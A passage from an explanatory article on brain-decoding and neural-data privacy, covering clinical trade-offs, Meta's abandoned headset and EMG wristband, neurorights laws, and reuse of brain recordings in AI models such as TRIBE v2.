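The technical hurdles that provide "a degree of security" against misuse also make brain decoding harder to use in the clinic, as Banville and colleagues acknowledged in January 2025. A locked-in patient needs a device that works at home, learns from little data, and produces the words the patient intends without any movement. Meeting each of these needs would remove a hurdle that currently protects everyone else from misuse.

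A portable device would remove one protection, since an operator would no longer have to bring a person to a specialised laboratory. A decoder that needed only a few minutes of data would remove another, because today nobody can build a good typing decoder without hours of recordings from the person. A decoder that did not rely on movement would remove a visible sign of what the person is doing. Someone at a keyboard can stop by lifting their hands, and everyone in the room can see that they have stopped.

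The device could still require deliberate effort. If it responds only to attempted typing, a patient can keep a thought private by not trying to type it, and an interrogator would learn nothing from a prisoner who refused to try. The privacy risk of a clinical device will therefore depend partly on which signals its designers choose to decode. Helping patients conflicts less with protecting privacy when the device decodes attempted typing than when it decodes imagined pictures or inner speech, which are closer to private thought.

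Designers would have to test this protection, because electrodes in the motor cortex have picked up counting that people did not mean to share. They could run the typing decoder while participants read, count or daydream, and measure how often it produces text. This test matters more for imagined typing than for attempted typing, since a person may idly imagine an action without wanting to communicate anything.

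Another risk is that the language model produces fluent but wrong text, which a locked-in patient might have no other way to correct. This could be serious if the text concerned medical treatment. A clinical device should therefore let the patient see the text and confirm or reject it before anyone acts on it. Yang and colleagues similarly write that live communication increasingly depends on feedback and user control as well as accuracy.

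The need for effort also protects patients only if others respect their silence. A healthy volunteer can say they want to stop, but when a locked-in patient stops trying, carers may not be able to tell whether the patient is refusing or tired, or whether the device is faulty. A simple "stop" signal that the device recognises separately from typing would help.

Consent cannot be a technical requirement for testing the unresponsive patients King aims to diagnose, although his team says it is one. Doctors run the test because they cannot ask the patient. A conscious patient can decline a test that involves following an instruction by ignoring the instruction, but a test that looks for the brain's response to speech only requires the patient to hear it. Either way, a relative or a doctor has to decide on the first scan, and the patient can object only if the test works well enough to allow a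 reply.

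## What worries neuroethicists about neural data and Meta's role?

Neuroethicists worry about what companies selling brain-sensing gadgets to the public will do with neural data, meaning recordings of the nervous system and whatever someone can infer from them. These companies face far fewer restrictions than hospitals, which must follow medical regulations and privacy rules when they record a patient's brain. Meta attracts particular attention because it earns most of its money from advertising and tried to build a thought-typing product before King's team published its first speech decoder.

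### The headset Facebook abandoned

In April 2017 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, announced a plan for a wearable device that would let people type by imagining themselves talking. Regina Dugan, a former director of the US military research agency DARPA, presented the plan at the company's developer conference. The company aimed for 100 words a minute without implanted electrodes, according to UploadVR's *Facebook Cancels Head-Mounted BCI Research, Will Focus On Wrist*.

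Journalists asked about privacy straight away. "We are not talking about decoding your random thoughts," Dugan said, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Wants To Read Your Mind*. She said the device would decode only words that people had already decided to share by sending them to the brain's speech centre. But Facebook would not tell The Intercept (2017) whether it would use brain activity for advertising. Futurism reported that when the law professor Jonathan Zittrain later challenged Mark Zuckerberg on the ethics of such a device, Zuckerberg replied that it would presumably be "something that someone would choose to use as a product". Both answers relied on users being willing, and neither limited what Facebook could do with the recordings it collected.

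The company's researchers built a prototype that shone near-infrared light through the skull, the method that Huth and Tang later simulated. Facebook Reality Labs' *Imagining a new interface* (2020) describes it as "bulky, slow, and unreliable". The researchers thought it might never decode imagined sentences, but hoped it could recognise a few imagined commands, such as "select" and "delete". Facebook also funded Edward Chang's work with implants at the University of California, San Francisco, to find out which brain signals a speech decoder needs. Facebook was fairly careful with those patients' data. Early on, it received some electrode recordings with the patients' identities removed, but it later stopped receiving them and left the data at the university.

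Facebook ended the headset project in July 2021. Facebook Reality Labs' *BCI milestone* (2021) says the company was no longer trying to let people type by imagining words, and would develop a wristband instead because the wristband had "a nearer-term path to market". Mark Chevillet, who had led the headset research, saw medical uses for brain-computer interfaces, "but that is not where our business is" (quoted in Futurism's *Facebook Abandons Plans for Mind-Reading Headset*).

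This history gives King's technical argument some support, because a well-funded team spent four years trying to decode imagined speech from outside the skull without producing a usable device. But Facebook gave a commercial reason for stopping, and said it still believed in the long-term potential of optical headsets.

### The wristband and its data

Meta now sells the wristband, which uses electromyography (EMG) to record electrical activity in the forearm and wrist muscles. The wearer can start music on a pair of Meta glasses by pinching finger and thumb, and can enter text by making handwriting movements. Facebook Reality Labs said that this "is not akin to mind reading", which is fair, since the signals have already left the brain on their way to the hand. It added that the wristband might eventually detect the mere intention to move a finger.

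Software on the wristband turns the signals into commands. Under Meta's *Wrist Input Privacy Notice* (2026), which took effect on 24 September 2026, Meta may ask a wearer who reports a fault to make gestures or handwrite words. The sensor data then goes to Meta's servers and stays linked to the wearer's account. Meta can use the data to fix the problem and also to develop its products, and keeps it until the wearer deletes it or closes the account. The notice does not mention advertising, and refers to a broader privacy policy for other terms.

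Nita Farahany, a legal scholar and ethicist at Duke University, noted in The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech* that Meta had decided to keep the wristband's data on the device "for now", but could quickly change its terms. She also expects neural sensors to become hard to avoid. Buyers can still choose glasses without them, but she compares the sensors to the heart-rate sensor in an Apple Watch, which every buyer now gets.

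The wristband came from Reality Labs, with the help of CTRL-labs, a startup Facebook bought in 2019, and not from King, who works on brain recordings at FAIR. Meta trained the wristband's software on data from about 200,000 consenting participants, according to VR & AR Wiki's *Meta Neural Band*, and it works for a new wearer without individual training. A brain decoder needs each person's own recordings, which is an obstacle to misuse that the wristband lacks.

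### King's account of Meta's role

King has said for years that his research is not meant to produce anything for sale. When his team published its speech decoder, he told Time that the work had no commercial purpose, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *By Reading Brainwaves, an A.I. Aims to Predict What Words People Listened*. The article also says that Meta did not direct the work from the top down. In February 2025 he told MIT Technology Review that the effort was "not at all toward products". When asked on StarTalk what Meta's end game was, he replied, "I actually don't know why Meta hired me in the first place," and said he could speak only for his own team.

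The denial is easy to believe about typing. A healthy person who wants to type without a keyboard can wear a wristband, so Meta has little reason to sell them a room-sized scanner. But Meta can profit from the research in other ways, such as through better AI, which King names as one of his aims. His answer on StarTalk is modest and probably honest, but it means he cannot say what the rest of Meta might do with his results.

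King points to the law as protection against misuse. He told StarTalk that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, constrains how researchers can use brain-imaging data, and that France does not allow anyone to use brain data for marketing. The French rule is broader than a ban on neuromarketing, since Article 16-14 of the Civil Code permits recording brain activity only for medicine, scientific research and, with limits, expert evidence in court. It also requires written consent that names the purpose. King's experiments are legal because they are scientific research, and the article does not exclude researchers who work for an advertising company.

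King's other safeguard is openness. He says his team publishes its research and shares its code because scientists should tell the public what is possible. Publishing lets outsiders find mistakes, as Jayalath and Parker Jones did with the word decoder, but it also gives everyone else the same tools.

### Yuste and the EEG caps

Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, leads a campaign for "neurorights", new human rights that would protect brain activity and neural data. Facebook said in 2021 that it regularly took part in discussions with his NeuroRights Initiative. In *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns* (2025), Yuste calls for urgent protection of neural data in consumer technology. Among his evidence, he cites several recent studies, "including one by Meta", that have shown "effective language decoding with EEG caps".

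Meta's results do not support that description. Yuste does not name the study, but he probably means the first version of Brain2Qwerty, which got about two-thirds of characters wrong with EEG. A cap bought in a shop would probably do worse, because, as Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* explains, manufacturers design consumer devices to look stylish or stay out of sight, not to make the best possible recording. In *Mental privacy*, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste go further and list "inner language" among the things that consumer devices can infer from the scalp. Neither version of Brain2Qwerty decoded inner language with any scanner, because the volunteers were typing.

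Yuste's case for regulation does not depend on this claim. In 2024 his foundation examined the user agreements of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies. He reports that all of them (Scientific American reports "nearly all") took full possession of users' data and that most allowed its sale to unspecified third parties. EEG can already roughly indicate whether someone is alert, focused, tired or anxious, and companies sell headsets that display these states as scores. Yuste warns that companies could target advertisements using people's moods or inner monologue, that employers could use the data in hiring, and that insurers could use it to set premiums or refuse care. Detecting moods is much more realistic than decoding an inner monologue, and an insurer could raise premiums without reading anyone's thoughts.

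By August 2025, Chile and the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul had amended their constitutions to protect brain activity and data. California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana had instead defined neural data as a type of personal data and applied their existing rules on sensitive data to it. Yuste favours this method because it is quick and does not require legislators to predict what the technology will do. In September 2025 three US senators proposed that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, review how the country should protect such data.

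### Laws that miss the inference

Farahany and the neuroethicist Marcello Ienca told Scientific American that they fear these laws will not be enough. The laws focus on direct recordings of nerve activity, but a company can combine those recordings with other digital data, infer someone's mental health or politics, and sell the inference.

Ienca said that adding neural data "is like giving steroids to the existing data economy". He gives the example of EEG, which can detect small voltage changes within hundreds of milliseconds of a person noticing something. Such a change reveals very little on its own, but a company that also knows what was on the screen at that moment can estimate how the person reacted to a particular post or product. After many such moments, it could put the person in a category, such as "anxious" or "likely to vote", and sell the category without selling a brain recording.

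Ienca and Farahany were discussing the whole field, not King, but their argument applies especially well to Meta because it already records what its users look at and do. A small headset company would have to buy that information. Meta currently lacks its users' brain signals, since its wristband measures muscle activity and King's scanners stay in laboratories. Other companies might supply them. Apple, for example, has patented a design for earphones with EEG sensors.

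### Reusing the volunteers' recordings

Brain recordings can also be used to train AI systems that the volunteers never heard of. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), which Farahany co-wrote, examines general-purpose AI systems trained on large collections of brain data. Developers typically hide a short stretch of a recording and train the model to predict it from what comes before and after. Nobody has to label the data, so developers can combine recordings, some decades old, from many hospitals and laboratories.

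A model trained in this way can learn a new task from very few examples. Hanley and colleagues describe one called BrainWave that needed only five to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease. This could be very useful to doctors, but it makes consent difficult. Someone who agreed to a sleep study could not have known that the recording would help train a system for diagnosing dementia, and the researchers could not have told them. Hanley and colleagues suggest that copyright and ownership, which dominate arguments about text and images, are a poor basis for rules about brain data, and that it would be better to think in terms of stewardship, dignity and collective governance.

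Their paper is about the field, but one of Meta's systems raises some of the same questions. In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, an AI model that predicts how a person's brain, measured by fMRI, would respond to video, sound and text. heise online's *Meta FAIR* attributes it to FAIR's Paris team, where King works. According to Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), the model was trained on data from more than 700 healthy volunteers and can make predictions for people outside that group. Meta hopes researchers will use it to test ideas without scanning someone each time, to study neurological disorders and to build better AI.

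Unlike a decoder, TRIBE v2 predicts brain activity from a film, so it cannot reveal what any particular person is thinking. But it does depend on reused recordings. The documentation of Brain Encoding Response Generator, a software package that includes TRIBE v2, lists four research datasets behind the model. Volunteers may well have agreed to let other scientists use their scans, and TRIBE v2 is a scientific project. It is harder to say whether that agreement should cover everything people might do with the model afterwards.

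The Keyword reports that Meta has not presented TRIBE v2 as an advertising tool, but that marketers are interested because it might let them test an advertisement's effect on the brain before anyone sees it. This kind of neuromarketing would not require a brain scan. France's restriction on recording brain activity was not written with such a tool in mind, and a marketer who only runs the model records nobody. The licence is a more direct barrier because it allows only non-commercial use. However, it does not stop Meta from using its own model commercially, although the terms of the original datasets might.

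A simpler problem is that volunteers cannot fully withdraw brain data that Meta has released openly. Meta has published the training code for both versions of Brain2Qwerty and the recordings from the first study, which it carried out with the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language in Spain. A volunteer can ask the researchers to delete a file, but nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded, or easily remove one person's influence from a model already trained on them. If Meta's $5 million data fund pays for new recordings, researchers can tell volunteers in advance that companies may train general models on the data, and let them refuse that use while still taking part.

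### Is "mind reading" itself hype?

Some of the alarm comes from exaggeration. One literature review found talk of mind reading in up to 91% of the articles it examined. Critics who call this language hype argue that it gives people a false idea of what the machines can do. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California who builds brain-computer interfaces, told Scientific American that "it's not magic", because training data, which is hard to obtain, limits what any decoder can detect.

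Coverage of Meta supports the critics. In Future Perfect's *Meta’s brain-to-text tech is here. We are not remotely ready* (2025), the Vox journalist Celia Ford describes Brain2Qwerty as decoding "unspoken sentences" and as a step towards wearable mind-reading devices. The volunteers didn't speak the sentences, but they were typing them. In August 2026 WIRED listed Meta among companies developing products that monitor or interpret brain activity, according to Slashdot's *Big Tech Wants to Harvest Your Thoughts*. The product Meta sells reads muscle activity. Companies have also contributed to the impression of mind reading. In 2017 Facebook asked, "What if you could type directly from your brain?"

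Ford's main worry still applies after the correction. She asks what it would mean for Meta to be the gatekeeper of brain-to-text technology, and argues that companies may misuse brain data unless governments make and enforce rules. A company could abuse its control over a typing decoder as well as over a mind reader. The exaggeration may even help the company, because it can more easily deny reading minds than explain what happens to a bug report.

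### Concerns that do not depend on reading thoughts

King's technical assurances are a good reply to the fear that a company will soon listen to people's inner monologue through a headset, but a weaker one to Farahany's example of a stolen PIN. She told The Record about researchers who hid prompts in a video game played by people wearing neural headsets. The players did not consciously notice the prompts, but the researchers used their brain responses to work out their PINs and addresses.

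This is consistent with King's point about passwords, because the researchers supplied the possible answers themselves and looked for signs of recognition rather than searching the players' thoughts. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, but an attacker who could test one position at a time would need only 40 different prompts, ten for each digit, and could repeat them to average out the noise. Farahany did not say how often the method worked, so it may be unreliable. But it gets around the defence King's team relies on, because a player who does not notice the prompts has no reason to count backward or name animals.

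Noise in neural data also doesn't protect people from someone who trusts a wrong reading. Farahany cites reports that workers in China had to wear EEG headsets while they saw communist messages, and says the state could treat their reactions as evidence against them. If the headset is inaccurate, a loyal worker might look disloyal. King's argument that decoders work poorly would help that worker only if the employer believed it.

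Farahany now thinks privacy rules alone are not enough. Scientific American reports that she and her colleagues want developers of brain-computer interfaces to have a fiduciary duty to their users, a legal obligation to act in the users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers must. The duty would cover both experimental and consumer devices. If legislators extended it to wristbands, Meta could still change its terms, but it would have to show that the change was good for the wearer.
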